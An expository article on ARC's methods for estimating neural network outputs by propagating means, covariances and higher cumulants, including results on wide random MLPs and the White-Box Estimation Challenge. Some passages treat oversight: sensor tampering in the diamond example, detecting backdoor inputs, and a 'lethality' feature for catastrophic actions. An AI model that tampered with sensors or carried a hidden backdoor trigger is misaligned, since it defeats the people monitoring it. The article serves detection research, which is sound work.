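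With continuous weights, gradient descent can adjust all the pairs together, but the result still depends on the starting point. Suppose we minimize the squared error plus a penalty of 0.1 times the sum of the weights. If the three weights start equal and below about 0.225, the penalty pushes them all to 0. If they start above that, they settle at about 0.98, which we can round to 1. The complete list has a better score than the empty list, 0.3 compared with 1, but a search that starts from the empty list will not find it.

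Interpretability researchers face a similar choice when they look for the parts of a network responsible for a behavior. According to the forum proposal, removing one part at a time shows only local effects, while optimizing over all parts together can find smaller sets that perform as well. Joint optimization also tends to leave out parts that make performance worse, even when they belong to the mechanism.

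### Choosing new directions

Sometimes no short list of pairs is good enough. Kuang and Lin describe a network that copies a standard Gaussian input into m hidden units and outputs their average. The output equals the input, so its variance is 1. If we treat the copies as independent, we estimate the variance as 1/m. With 1,000 copies, tracking 1,000 pairs raises the estimate only from 0.001 to 0.003, because all 499,500 pairs contribute equally.

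All the hidden units move together, so a single direction in the space of activations describes them completely. If we describe the layer by its position along this direction, there are no covariances left to track.

ARC's tail-risk post proposes learning such directions, or *features*, at each layer. It models the activations as a sum

a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + aₘvₘ,

where the vectors v are fixed and the strengths a are independent random variables. One feature that affects 100 activations accounts for 4,950 correlated pairs. The idea comes from sparse autoencoders, which learn features that are mostly inactive on any given input. Ordinary sparse autoencoders learn from sampled activations, whereas ARC's version would compute the features of one layer from those of the previous layer, using an analytic bound on the KL divergence.

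Independence is a better default assumption when activations are described using features, but specifying the feature vectors takes information, and minimizing the proposed loss can select the wrong features. KL divergence is an average, so minimizing it favors features that describe typical behavior. ARC gives the example of a "lethality" feature that predicts catastrophic actions but is almost useless for modeling ordinary inputs. *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* lists finding a better loss as a major open question.

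ARC did test a simpler method of this kind on language models. A language model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit. In the Alignment Research Center's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models*, the model always picks the token with the highest logit, and the task is to estimate how often it picks a particular one. The method, Quadratic Logit Decomposition, works as follows in *Estimating Rare Language Model Outputs*:

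1. Run the model on n random inputs and record the vectors of logits.
2. Choose an important direction, and split each vector into a part along it and a part perpendicular to it.
3. Combine every parallel part with every perpendicular part, which gives n² artificial vectors.
4. Report the fraction of these in which the target token has the highest logit.

The third step assumes the two parts are independent. Suppose the model produces the token only when each part meets a condition, and each condition has a probability of 1 in 1,000. If the conditions are independent, 10,000 runs will probably never produce the token. But each condition will hold in about 10 runs, so about 100 of the 100 million combinations will produce it, which gives the correct estimate of one in a million.

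Wu reports that methods of this kind clearly outperformed naive sampling in experiments, but that importance sampling did better still. Importance sampling picks inputs that are more likely to produce the target token, then corrects for that bias. The experiments support splitting logits along a chosen direction. They did not test a mask of covariances, and they began with sampled logits instead of deducing the distribution from the weights.

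### Choosing a family of distributions

Wu groups Gaussian activation modeling and its relatives under the name *deduction-projection estimators*. These alternate between a deduction step, which computes exactly how the next layer transforms the current distribution, and a projection step, which replaces the result with the closest member of a simpler family of distributions. Without the projections, the final answer would be exact, but the distributions would usually become too complicated to compute.

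We define such an estimator by choosing the family, a measure of closeness and a way to find the closest member. With Gaussians and KL divergence, the result is full covariance propagation. If we allow only Gaussians with independent coordinates, the projection keeps the means and variances and drops every covariance, like the empty mask. The basic version of mean propagation in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* is even simpler, keeping only one average variance for the whole layer. Keeping a separate variance for each activation would give a smaller error, according to the paper.

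Choosing a family can replace choosing both a list and a fill-in rule. In the earlier three-variable chain, for example, the family could be the Gaussians in which X and Z are independent given Y. The closest member keeps both covariances of 0.9, and the independence assumption then gives X and Z a covariance of 0.81, which is the maximum-entropy value.

A different family can also solve problems that no list of covariances can. In the example where a hidden value is 0 or 2, a family that allows two separate peaks would recognize that the value never exceeds 3. Wu suggests mixtures of Gaussians or sums of independent features as more expressive families, and he used a method based on Gaussian mixtures to improve small recurrent networks on an algorithmic task. Almost all small changes to the weights leave such a network's accuracy unchanged, so gradient descent cannot optimize accuracy directly.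 The deductive estimate of the accuracy varies smoothly, and Wu found that training on estimates of this type often led to higher accuracy than training on the usual loss function. In each case the designer chose the family, and the experiments do not show how to find a suitable one automatically for an unfamiliar network.

### Trained networks and their first two cumulants

Whether Gaussian fits are good enough for trained networks is partly an empirical question, and physicists had studied it independently of ARC. In *Decomposing neural networks as mappings of correlation functions* (2022), Fischer, René and colleagues tracked the means and covariances of data through small feed-forward networks. They used a separate Gaussian for each class of input, such as each handwritten digit, and so described the whole dataset as a mixture of Gaussians.

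They had two reasons to expect this to work. First, when a network is trained on mean squared error, its expected loss depends only on the means and covariances of its outputs for each class. Second, when a layer is wide and its weights are only weakly related, the sums entering the next layer are nearly Gaussian. But training can create relations between the weights, so the second reason needed testing.

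Their main test used MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits in images of 28 × 28 pixels. The networks had one to four hidden layers of 100 units, with z + 0.5z² as the nonlinear function. Fischer and colleagues compared three ways of training them, always measuring accuracy on real test images:

| Training method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| real images | about 94% or more |
| random samples from one Gaussian per digit | 2.4 points lower |
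| propagated means and covariances only | 3.3 points lower |

Most of the accuracy loss comes from replacing the images with Gaussians. Restricting the later layers to means and covariances lowers accuracy by only about another 0.9 points. Fischer and colleagues conclude that the input layer picks up some higher-order structure and that the later layers mostly process means and covariances.

These percentages compare networks that learned from different information and do not measure how accurately covariance propagation predicts the output of a network trained on real images. A more direct comparison used an artificial two-input task based on the logical operation XOR. The predicted output distribution was close to the true one for both random and trained networks, but the difference was larger after training and grew somewhat with depth.

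Fischer and colleagues also built a task in which the two classes have identical means and covariances. Ordinary networks reached about 96% accuracy, but networks trained on means and covariances did no better than chance. Adding the third cumulants of the input, in the first layer only, almost closed the gap. On CIFAR-10, a set of small color photographs, training on means and covariances gave slightly higher accuracy than training on the images themselves (37.6% versus 34.8%). Both figures are poor for this dataset, and Fischer and colleagues argue that fully connected networks with so many inputs are largely limited to Gaussian statistics.

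None of these experiments selected particular covariances. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so each digit has 307,720 covariances, including variances, and about 81 million third cumulants. The results suggest that tracking all pairs can describe some small networks reasonably well, but they give no evidence that a short list of pairs would be enough.

Later studies give reasons for caution about larger networks and longer training. *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity* (2024) tested networks on artificial data that matched the training data only in its low-order statistics. The networks did well on this data early in training but later lost that ability, suggesting that they had come to rely on higher-order structure. In language models, *Probing Geometry of Next Token Prediction Using Cumulant Expansion* (2025) found that the cumulants of the logits increase during training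 before leveling off. Neither result rules out a short list of correlations, but a list containing only pairs may become less adequate as a network learns.

### A value computed twice

The most serious objection to layer-by-layer modeling comes from ARC. Suppose h is a pseudorandom function that outputs 1 on half of all inputs and 0 on the other half. A network's first layer takes x and passes on the pair (x, h(x)). The second layer computes h(x) again and outputs 1 if the two values agree. They always agree, so the network's true average output is 1.

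If h is complicated enough, the model of the first layer can't represent the relation between x and h(x), so it treats h(x) as a coin toss independent of x. At the second layer, the model has no information about how this value was computed, so when the network computes h(x) again, the model treats the new value as another independent coin toss. It therefore estimates the probability that the two values agree as 0.5.

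Adding pairs to the list does not help. Even if we list the covariance of the two copies of h(x), the estimator computes it from its model of the first layer, in which x and h(x) are unrelated, and gets 0. Larger groups might help if h has a simple form. For example, suppose x consists of 20 independent inputs, each +1 or −1, and h(x) is their product. Any 20 of the 21 values in the first layer are independent, so the lowest-order cumulant that reflects the relation involves all 21. If h is pseudorandom, it may not have even this much structure to list.

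The error grows quickly with the number of checks a network makes. With 30 different functions, each computed once and then checked, the estimated probability that all the checks succeed would be 2⁻³⁰, or about one in a billion, while the true probability is still 1. A forum reply to ARC raises the same problem for catastrophic behavior. A model might behave catastrophically only if many pieces of evidence indicate that some event has happened. If the estimator doesn't account for their common cause, it will underestimate the risk by a factor that grows exponentially with the number of checks.

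ARC suggests fixing this by modeling all the layers together. A *joint model* could represent h(x) with a single coin toss that both layers use. Building this model would only require recognizing that the two computations give the same result, not understanding h or predicting its value. The estimate would then be 1.

This solves the example, but recognizing the repeated computation can be hard. It is easy if both layers use identical weights for h. If they compute h in different ways, checking that they always agree can be as hard as proving that a logical formula has no solution. Including pairs across layers also makes the search larger. A network with ten layers of 1,000 activations each has about 5 million pairs within layers and 50 million in total.

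According to the forum proposal that introduced masks, it is unclear how to build a joint model analytically. The proposal suggests fitting one Gaussian to activations sampled from all the layers, which would include covariances between layers. But this Gaussian would only describe which activations occur together, not how the network computes one from another. Adding a penalty when the model of one layer disagrees with the result of pushing the previous layer's model forward might partly restore the connection to the network's computation.

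ARC also objects to joint probability distributions in general. Suppose we think a network with N possible inputs is equally likely to output 0 on all of them or to output 1 on exactly one and 0 on the rest. A reasonable estimate of its average output is then 1/(2N). A joint distribution that allows only activations the network can produce corresponds to some distribution of inputs, so it can give a nonzero estimate only by including the exceptional input, which may be infeasible to find. A joint distribution that also allows impossible combinations of activations may predict that the network's internal consistency checks will sometimes fail, even though they never do.

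For this reason, *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* suggests keeping a set of averages and covariances that need not come from any distribution, as long as the estimator has found no contradiction among them. This makes the proposal more like the earlier lists of cumulants. The joint model therefore shows which connection the layer-by-layer method misses, but it does not yet give an algorithm for finding such connections.

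### Applying a list to one input

For anomaly detection, we would use the tracked correlations to check whether the usual explanation of a network's behavior also covers a new input. ARC planned to do this by predicting the output on the new input from the features in its explanation of the network's behavior on trusted inputs. Flagging inputs with unusual activations would be simpler, but Neyman (2023), in *Heuristic Arguments*, objects that this treats every direction in activation space as equally important, though some affect the output much more than others. The relevant feature might also be nonlinear, such as a product of three activations.

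Suppose a circuit outputs a² + bc, where a is a standard Gaussian. On trusted inputs, exactly one of b and c is 0, and the other is equally likely to be 3 or −3. The product bc is then always 0, so the variance of a fully explains the average output of 1. A new input with a = 3, b = 3 and c = 0 gives an output of 9 in the usual way, through a². An input with a = 0 and b = c = 3 also gives 9, but through bc. This second input is unusual because b and c are both nonzero, although neither b = 3 nor c = 3 is unusual by itself.

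Covariance propagation cannot distinguish these cases as it stands, because a single input has no variances or covariances. The forum proposal tentatively suggests a method based on Wick products, which are products with their expected parts subtracted. For a node that multiplies x and y, it estimates the value on one input as

μ + E[x](y − E[y]) + E[y](x − E[x]) + m[(x − E[x])(y − E[y]) − Cov(x, y)].

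Here μ is the estimated average of the node, and m is 1 if the pair is on the list and 0 otherwise. (In the proposal, x appears in both of the middle terms, evidently by mistake.) If the pair is on the list, the formula reduces to the exact product, xy. Otherwise, it gives a linear approximation around the averages.

In the example, the list contains (a, a) but not (b, c). For the first input, the method estimates 9 + 0 = 9, which matches the output. For the second, it estimates 0 + 0 = 0, which leaves the whole output of 9 unexplained, as we want from an anomaly detector.

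The proposal leaves open its details and whether the method deserves its name. On the simplest reading, the method sometimes disagrees with the estimator it extends. If we list only (t, s) in the six-node circuit, the formula gives the exact output on every input, and these outputs average 1. Sparse covariance propagation with the same list estimates the average as 0, because it also needs the two earlier pairs. So a list that is enough to reproduce each output may not be enough to explain their average.

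The formula also applies only to products, and the proposal does not extend it to networks with functions like ReLU. An alternative in the proposal is to score an input by how improbable its activations are under the fitted Gaussians. If the Gaussians come from sampled activations and include every covariance, this is ordinary outlier detection and has the limitations Neyman describes.

A list that is too short can miss anomalies. Suppose the output is p + q − r, and q and r are always equal on trusted inputs. An argument that tracks only p gives the right output on those inputs. On a new input, q might be 0 while a different mechanism cancels r. The output still equals p, so the short argument does not flag the input, even though the network produced the output in a new way.

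The 99.9% test that Xu described is stricter. ARC's general version sets the threshold at 1 − ε, where ε is small but larger than the share of the trusted behavior due to bad causes such as tampering. In terms of tracked sets, we would drop whatever correlations we can without losing the usual effect, and treat an input as suspicious if its output no longer follows from the remaining correlations.

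This could flag ordinary inputs too. If a billion equally important mechanisms produce the behavior and ε is one in a billion, we can drop any one of them. An input that depends on that mechanism then looks suspicious even if nothing is wrong. ARC considers these errors manageable, but sees harmless novelty, which Filan also raised, as a more severe problem. If nobody tried to steal the diamond in training, a clever new defense against a thief could look as abnormal as tampering with the cameras.

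ARC's possible answer relies on a second sensor, a pressure plate under the diamond. When the diamond is safe, the camera and the plate both show it, so variation in the diamond's safety creates a covariance between the sensors. The explanation must include this covariance to account for the trusted data. A thief who tampers with both sensors also creates a covariance, but it contributes almost nothing to the trusted data, so the explanation can omit it.

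The test is to search for an explanation that accounts for each sensor's reading separately on the new input but for as little as possible of the sensors' agreement. If a new defense keeps the diamond safe, any such explanation must include the diamond's safety, so it also explains why the sensors agree. If a thief has tampered with the sensors, an explanation can account for each reading without explaining the agreement. Wu describes a similar check, which raises an alarm only if some explanation of the usual behavior predicts that the sensors will disagree.

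This approach depends on an explanation that separates the two sources of covariance, and ARC mostly set it aside until it had a better account of explanations. In 2022, ARC was working on a narrower problem, in which someone trains a network to produce large outputs on special "backdoor" inputs and behave normally on others. The detector is given the network and a suspicious input, and must determine whether the backdoor caused the output. ARC further restricted the problem to networks for which covariance propagation already predicts the variance of the output on normal inputs.

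## Wide random networks: a tracked set derived from theory

Searching a network for important covariances is hard, partly because nobody knows in advance where they will be. But if the weights are random, we can work out the typical size of each kind of cumulant before looking at any particular network. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, ARC used these sizes to decide what to track, and the resulting estimator beats sampling on networks that are wide enough for their depth.

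### One network, many inputs

The paper studies the *multilayer perceptron* (MLP), the plain feed-forward network from the previous section. It has n inputs, n outputs and L hidden layers of n neurons each. The weights are independent Gaussians with mean 0 and variance 2/n, which keeps activations at roughly the same scale from layer to layer. The inputs are independent standard Gaussians. The estimator receives all the weights of one network and has to return the average of each output over the inputs.

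Most of the theory of wide networks instead averages over random networks. Here that average is always 0, because the weights leading to an output are as likely to be positive as negative. For a wide ReLU network with one hidden layer, guessing 0 is about as accurate as averaging two random runs. In ARC's problem, the randomness of the weights matters only for scoring, since the mean squared error is an average over many networks.

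Sampling is the baseline to beat. One run takes about n² steps per layer, and an error of ε² requires about 1/ε² runs. So for a fixed number of layers, sampling takes time proportional to n²/ε².

### From one layer to the next

ARC's algorithm computes cumulants up to a chosen order K at every layer. It starts with the inputs, whose only nonzero cumulants are their variances.

Let X be the activations of one layer and Z = WX the weighted sums that enter the next. Cumulants are linear in each of their variables, so

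κ(Zᵢ, Zⱼ) = Σ (over a and b) Wᵢₐ Wⱼᵦ κ(Xₐ, Xᵦ), with β standing for b,

and longer cumulants follow the same pattern. This step is exact. For cumulants of order r, it takes about nʳ⁺¹ steps if we multiply in one index at a time.

The activation function is harder. An arithmetic circuit uses only sums and products, which have exact rules, but ReLU is neither. ARC therefore expands it in *Hermite polynomials*. The first few are

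He₀ = 1, He₁ = x, He₂ = x² − 1, He₃ = x³ − 3x.

If x is a standard Gaussian variable, any two different Hermite polynomials are uncorrelated. A function φ then has the expansion

φ(x) = c₀ + c₁He₁(x) + (c₂/2!)He₂(x) + (c₃/3!)He₃(x) + …,

where cₖ is the average of φ(x)Heₖ(x). If we stop at some degree, we get the polynomial of that degree with the smallest mean squared error. For ReLU, the expansion begins

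0.399 + 0.5x + 0.199(x² − 1) − 0.017(x⁴ − 6x² + 3).

The algorithm uses a separate expansion for each neuron, based on a Gaussian with that neuron's estimated mean and variance. Substituting these expansions gives each cumulant of the activations as a sum of products of cumulants of Z. For example, if Z has variance 1, the average activation is approximately

E[φ(Z)] ≈ c₀ + (c₃/6) κ(Z, Z, Z) + (c₄/24) κ(Z, Z, Z, Z).

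The first term is the estimate from a Gaussian fit, and the other two correct for the difference between Z and a Gaussian. Higher cumulants can therefore improve an estimate even when the goal is only an average.

For two jointly Gaussian variables with mean 0, variance 1 and correlation ρ, the covariance after the activation function is

c₁²ρ + c₂²ρ²/2! + c₃²ρ³/3! + …,

which for ReLU is 0.25ρ + 0.080ρ² + 0.007ρ⁴ + …. These series have infinitely many terms, so the algorithm needs a rule for where to stop.

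### How large each cumulant is

Each entry of Z adds up n activations with random weights. By the central limit theorem, we would expect it to be nearly Gaussian, with higher cumulants that shrink as the network gets wider. For polynomial activation functions, ARC proved the following upper limits on how the average squared size of a cumulant depends on n, ignoring constant factors:

| Order | Most cumulants | Cumulants where every neuron appears an even number of times |
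|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | – |
| 2 | 1/n | 1 |
| 3 | 1/n² | – |
| 4 | 1/n³ | 1/n² |
| 5 | 1/n⁴ | – |
| 6 | 1/n⁵ | 1/n⁴ |

The last column includes variances and fourth cumulants such as κ(Zᵢ, Zᵢ, Zⱼ, Zⱼ). We can call these *paired* cumulants.

The proof depends on a bound on sums of products of cumulants. When the cumulants in a product are linked by shared neurons, the sum of that product over all choices of neurons grows no faster than n, however many neurons we sum over. For example, the squares of all the covariances in a layer, including the variances, add up to at most a multiple of n. There are about n² covariances between different neurons, so their squares average at most about 1/n. There are n³ third cumulants, so their squares average at most about 1/n². ARC proves the general bound by induction, one layer at a time.

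To reach an error of 1/nᴷ, the algorithm has to keep every cumulant whose squared size is larger than that. With K = 2, it keeps only the means and covariances. With K = 3, it also needs all the third cumulants and the paired fourth cumulants. The paired fourth cumulants have a squared size of 1/n², and omitting them would leave an error of that size in the formula for E[φ(Z)]. For every odd K, the paired cumulants of order K + 1 are similarly too large to ignore.

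The algorithm doesn't have to store all the paired cumulants, because the random weights mix the neurons so thoroughly that κ(Zᵢ, Zᵢ, Zⱼ, Zⱼ) is nearly the same for every pair of different neurons. Its value depends mainly on the sum of κ(Xₐ, Xₐ, Xᵦ, Xᵦ) over the whole previous layer. ARC calls this sum the *full trace*. At a width of 256, it replaces about 33,000 paired cumulants. With K = 1, the full trace is the total variance of the layer, which is why ARC's version of mean propagation keeps an average variance along with the means.

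### When a neuron appears twice

The sizes in the table also determine where to cut off the series for covariances. In a network of width 256, two neurons typically have a correlation of about 1/√256, or 1/16. The first term of the ReLU series is then 0.0156, and the second is 0.0003. Keeping only the first term makes the covariance about 2% too small, and this error shrinks as the width increases.

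A variance is the covariance of a neuron with itself, so ρ is 1. The first term gives 0.25, which is 27% below the true value of 0.341. Adding more terms reduces the error, but the error left after any finite number of terms doesn't depend on the network's width.

ARC avoids this by calculating variances directly, as the average of φ(Z)² minus the square of the average of φ(Z). Both averages are integrals over a single Gaussian variable, and for ReLU they have exact formulas. For longer cumulants, the algorithm replaces repeated neurons with powers. For example,

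κ(Xᵢ, Xᵢ, Xⱼ) = κ(Xᵢ², Xⱼ) − 2 κ(Xᵢ, Xⱼ) κ(Xᵢ).

The first term on the right is a *power cumulant*, a cumulant of powers of different neurons. The algorithm finds it by expanding both φ and φ² in Hermite polynomials. This moves everything that doesn't shrink as width grows into the Hermite coefficients, so the algorithm can safely cut off the rest of the series.

With K = 2, the whole procedure is short. Let μ be the vector of means and Σ the covariance matrix.

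1. Replace μ with Wμ and Σ with WΣWᵀ.
2. For each neuron i, take a Gaussian with mean μᵢ and variance Σᵢᵢ. Compute the average of φ, the average of φ² and the average slope of φ, written sᵢ.
3. Use the first two averages to set the new mean and variance. Multiply each covariance Σᵢⱼ between different neurons by sᵢsⱼ.
4. Repeat for every hidden layer, then apply the last weight matrix to the means.

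For ReLU, sᵢ is the probability that the neuron's input is positive. Step 3 therefore multiplies a covariance by the probabilities that each of the two neurons is active.

### Getting more accuracy from the same computation

ARC judges a tracked set by its mean squared error for a given amount of arithmetic. This measure lets us compare K = 2 and K = 3 directly with sampling, and led ARC to two variations on the basic algorithm.

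The *augmented* version tracks more. It adds every group of cumulants that takes only about nᴷ steps to process and would otherwise contribute an error of order 1/nᴷ. With K = 3, it replaces the single full trace with n² partial sums, one for each pair j and k:

Σ (over i) κ(Xᵢ, Xᵢ, Xⱼ, Xₖ).

The error still shrinks as 1/n³, but with a smaller constant. In ARC's operation counts, the largest term stays the same and the next largest rises only slightly, from 252n³L to 260n³L.

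The *factorized* version tracks the same cumulants and gives the same estimate, but it stores the highest-order ones more compactly. At a width of 256, the third cumulants form an array of 16.8 million entries, and passing it through a weight matrix takes about n⁴ steps. But the entries are not unrelated numbers. The Gaussian inputs have no third cumulants, so the first ones arise when the activation function acts on correlated neurons. Up to constants, they are mostly products such as

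Cov(Zᵢ, Zⱼ) Cov(Zⱼ, Zₖ).

We can therefore build the array from three smaller tables A, B and C. Each entry is the sum of AᵢₘBⱼₘCₖₘ over the columns m, averaged over the possible orders of i, j and k. To pass the array through a weight matrix W, the algorithm multiplies each table by W, which takes about n³ steps if the number of columns is proportional to n.

The tables grow because each layer adds 6n columns, so the time for K = 3 is proportional to n³L², compared with n⁴L for the basic version. For any K of at least 3, factorizing changes the time from nᴷ⁺¹L to nᴷL². The largest terms in ARC's counts for K = 3 are 30n³L² with factorizing and (7/3)n⁴L without it, so at width 256 with four hidden layers, factorizing reduces the computation by a factor of about five. In a network that is deep enough relative to its width, factorizing takes more computation than the basic version.

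### The two theorems

ARC proved two results about networks with a fixed number of layers and polynomial activation functions. Both concern the error averaged over random weights, in the limit of large width.

- The basic algorithm achieves a mean squared error of order ε² in time of order n²/ε², the same as sampling.
- If ε² is at most of order 1/n², the factorized algorithm achieves this error in time of order n/ε², which is faster than sampling by a factor of n.

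The tolerance ε may depend on n, but it must not shrink faster than every fixed power of 1/n. This keeps K bounded.

The choice of K determines the running times. The algorithm uses the smallest K for which 1/nᴷ is at most ε². Since K − 1 doesn't meet this condition, nᴷ⁻¹ is less than 1/ε². The basic version takes about nᴷ⁺¹ steps, which is less than n²/ε², and the factorized version is faster by a factor of n.

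The first theorem guarantees only that the algorithm matches sampling's running time, because it has to cover the least favorable tolerances. If ε² is exactly 1/n², K = 2 is enough and the algorithm takes about n³ steps, while sampling takes n⁴. If the tolerance is slightly stricter, the algorithm needs K = 3, and the basic version also takes n⁴ steps.

Treating the depth as fixed hides a large dependence on depth. ARC conjectures, but has not proved, that the error divided by the variance of one run is at most a constant times (L/n)ᴷ. The theorems also don't cover ReLU, whose Hermite expansion, unlike a polynomial's, has infinitely many terms. Its coefficients can become very large when a neuron has a small variance. ARC does not expect the full series to converge at any fixed width, but it expects the error of a suitably truncated series to shrink as the width grows, and it believes that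 a proof is possible with more work.

These results are a special case of ARC's *matching sampling principle*, which remains a conjecture in general. The average-case form of the principle is that, for any architecture and level of precision, some mechanistic estimator does at least as well as sampling on random networks with that architecture. ARC's *A Mike's-Eye View* calls the algorithm for wide networks one of the "crown jewels" of this approach.

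### Measured errors

ARC tested all four versions (basic, augmented, factorized, and both modifications together) on ReLU networks with widths from 4 to 256 and 2 to 12 hidden layers, using K from 1 to 4. For each setting, it averaged the squared error over all outputs and five random networks. It estimated the true averages from 2³⁴ (about 17 billion) sampled inputs, far more than any tested method could use with the compute it was allowed. ARC measured compute in floating-point operations, the basic steps of computer arithmetic.

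The results use variance-normalized error, on which sampling with N runs scores exactly 1/N. At width 256, the two factorized versions compared with sampling as follows:

| Hidden layers | Result at equal computation |
|---|---|
| 2 | error about 1,000 times smaller than sampling |
| 4 | error about 10 to 100 times smaller |
| 8 | error larger than sampling once K reaches 4 |

With one hidden layer, the algorithm is exact, because the sums entering that layer are Gaussian. ARC also tried quasi-Monte Carlo sampling, which spreads its inputs more evenly than random draws. This improved on ordinary sampling by a factor of 1 to 10, much less than the best cumulant methods did on the shallower networks.

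In networks with four hidden layers, the error followed 1/nᴷ closely once the width was large. In narrow networks, especially those with many layers, a higher K sometimes made the estimate worse. At width 256, the error grew roughly in proportion to Lᴷ as ARC added layers, which fits the conjecture, whereas sampling doesn't get less accurate with depth.

We can combine the conjecture with the running time to see how the advantage should change. The factorized version takes about nᴷL² steps, enough for nᴷ⁻²L sampling runs. Dividing the error of those runs by (L/n)ᴷ gives an advantage proportional to

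n²/Lᴷ⁺¹.

Doubling the width should multiply the advantage by 4, while doubling the depth should divide it by 16 for K = 3 and by 32 for K = 4. With K = 4, going from two hidden layers to eight would divide the advantage by 1,024, enough to cancel a 1,000-fold advantage. This calculation is rough, but it agrees with where the algorithm began to lose. ARC expects the algorithm to win again at eight layers if the network is wide enough.

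The algorithm compares better with sampling when measured by arithmetic operations than by running time. ARC's code repeats many calculations that an efficient program would do only once, and the published counts leave out the repeats. By running time, the algorithm still beat sampling with two hidden layers, but its performance was generally worse. ARC attributes most of this to parts of the code written in slow Python, which account for few of the operations but most of the time.

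ARC found similar results with two other activation functions, GELU and tanh. For these, it computed the Hermite coefficients by evaluating each function at 100 fixed points and taking a weighted average. ARC concedes that this step is arguably not "sample-free", although it involves only one variable at a time and doesn't require running the network.

### Removing the correction terms

To check that its analysis had identified the right terms, ARC tested an ablated version of the algorithm that kept the same maximum order K but lacked power cumulants and, for odd K, the full trace. The error stopped shrinking as the networks got wider, and the ablated version could no longer compete with sampling.

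ARC removed both parts together, but the two simplest cases show their effects separately. With K = 1, only the trace matters, because the algorithm tracks no cumulants in which a neuron could repeat. With K = 2, there is no extra trace, so any difference comes from the power cumulants.

The ReLU series shows why the error in the second case does not shrink as the network gets wider. Cutting the series off after the first term makes the estimated variances of the first hidden layer 27% too small. For a neuron in the second layer whose input has mean 0, the estimated standard deviation of the input and the estimated average activation are then both about 14% too small. These percentages are the same at a width of 100 and a width of a million.

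Similarly, in the earlier arithmetic circuits, a list of all the means and pairs gave the wrong variance for a product. In both cases, a list of every term up to a certain order can still omit a large one. A term's importance depends on its size, and order is only a rough guide to size.

### Methods that stop at covariances

Others had passed means and covariances through a network analytically before ARC did. Formulas for the mean and variance of a ReLU with a Gaussian input go back at least to 1999. In 2024, Wright, Nakahira and Moura published the series for covariances given above, which ARC's formula extends to cumulants of any order. Fischer and colleagues had also described how to use higher cumulants, but mostly implemented and analyzed means and covariances.

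With K = 2, ARC keeps only the first term of the series for the covariance between two different neurons, whereas Kuang and Lin's formulas give that covariance exactly. According to ARC's analysis, the exact formulas would barely change the error in wide random networks. They also can't make the error shrink faster than 1/n², because they still leave out the third and fourth cumulants.

The exact formulas matter more when neurons are strongly correlated. In the example from the previous section, two neurons had inputs with a correlation of 0.9, and the covariance of their activations was 0.296. The first term of the series gives 0.225, which is 24% too small. Training can produce correlations this strong, so ARC's shortcut may be a poor choice for a trained network even though it loses almost no accuracy in a random one.

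Covariance methods are also useful when the covariances themselves are the goal. Kuang and Lin (2026), in *Assumed Density Filtering and Smoothing with Neural Network Surrogate Models*, used an analytic formula of this type to track the state of a changing system from noisy measurements, with a neural network as the model of the system. Such a filter needs an estimate of its prediction's uncertainty as well as an accurate average. Kuang and Lin report better state estimates on two test systems.

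### An estimate without an argument

The algorithm for wide random networks reads all the weights, but its tracked set depends only on K, so it treats two networks with the same width and depth the same way. It therefore doesn't use a heuristic argument about the particular network. In the framework of Christiano and colleagues, it provides the default estimate that an argument would then revise.

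For these networks, ARC has proved that the untracked cumulants are small on average, at least for polynomial activation functions. The fill-in rule, which presumes that they are zero, is therefore supported by a theorem about random weights.

That theorem does not extend to networks with more structure. In the earlier network that copies its input into 1,000 hidden units, every correlation is 1, however many copies there are. As with the guarantees for random circuits, the error is also an average over random weights, so the theorems allow large errors on rare networks. Training could well produce one of these.

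ARC itself claims good guarantees for the method only before training, and calls the result an early step in its announcement. For partly trained networks, the paper suggests dividing the weights into a structured part, which training has selected, and a remainder that can still be treated as random. The structured part would need its own explanation. ARC also used the algorithm to estimate rare events and to train a small network to imitate another, but both applications started from random networks.

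## Deep random networks: fitting the propagation rule to data

The Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) algorithm for wide random networks becomes less accurate with depth, and ARC tested it only on networks of up to 12 hidden layers. In May 2026, ARC and the competition platform AIcrowd opened the White-Box Estimation Challenge to find better methods. *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* says the organizers strongly expect the best possible algorithm to avoid sampling entirely. The rules still allow any method, including sampling.

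### Rules and results so far

Entrants submit a program that receives the weights of a random ReLU network and estimates the average activation of every neuron for standard Gaussian inputs. Only the last layer counts toward the score. According to AIcrowd's *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE* (2026), the networks in the first prize round had 32 layers of width 256, and the budget was 2.72 × 10¹¹ floating-point operations per network. Running a network once takes about 4.2 million operations, so the budget covers about 65,000 runs. The organizers computed the reference averages from about 15,000 times as many runs.

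The score for each network is

mean squared error × max(0.1, fraction of the budget used),

and lower is better. (The warm-up rules from AIcrowd have 0.5 in place of 0.1, which is the value that entrants give for Phase 1.) Above 10% of the budget, a plain sampler gains nothing from more runs, because doubling them halves the error but doubles the fraction used.

Errors and scores in this section are in millionths. *A Technique Census of Phase 1* (jamesrahenry, 2026), a participant's survey of the published entries, reports that the grader's Monte Carlo comparison averaged 0.647. The leading entry on the public board scored 0.0185, about 35 times lower, but its author had not published the method. The organizers had removed two entries with lower scores.

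As of early October 2026, there were no official final results. The organizers said in AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026) that they were still re-evaluating the Phase 1 entries privately, and that the best methods had tended to be variations of sampling. For Phase 2, which accepts submissions until 17 October, they chose networks of width 1,024 with 16 layers to make cumulant propagation more competitive.

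The entrants' reports described below are not peer-reviewed, and several entrants used AI systems to write their code and text.

### Why errors survive 32 layers

With a fixed tracked set, the estimator omits something at every layer. Suppose each layer adds an error b to the estimated means and passes on a fraction g of the error it receives:

e₀ = 0

eₗ = g eₗ₋₁ + b.

If g is 0.5, old errors die out and the total never exceeds 2b. After 32 layers, the total is 9.7b if g is 0.9 and 32b if g is 1. When g is 1, the squared error is therefore 1,024b². It would average only 32b² if the new errors were independent and equally likely to be positive or negative, so errors that consistently have the same sign produce a much larger total error.

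*Competing with Sampling by Moment Propagation* (2026), one of the entrants' reports, reports a gain of about 1 for the means. The setup roughly explains why. Each neuron adds up n errors using weights of variance 2/n, which doubles the average squared error. The ReLU then multiplies each neuron's error by the probability that its input is positive. In early layers this probability is about 1/2 for most neurons, so each layer multiplies the average squared error by about 2 × 1/4 = 1/2. Deeper in the network, more neurons are either on for nearly every input or off for nearly every input. When half are always on and half always off, the average squared probability is 1/2, and the factor becomes 2 × 1/2 = 1.

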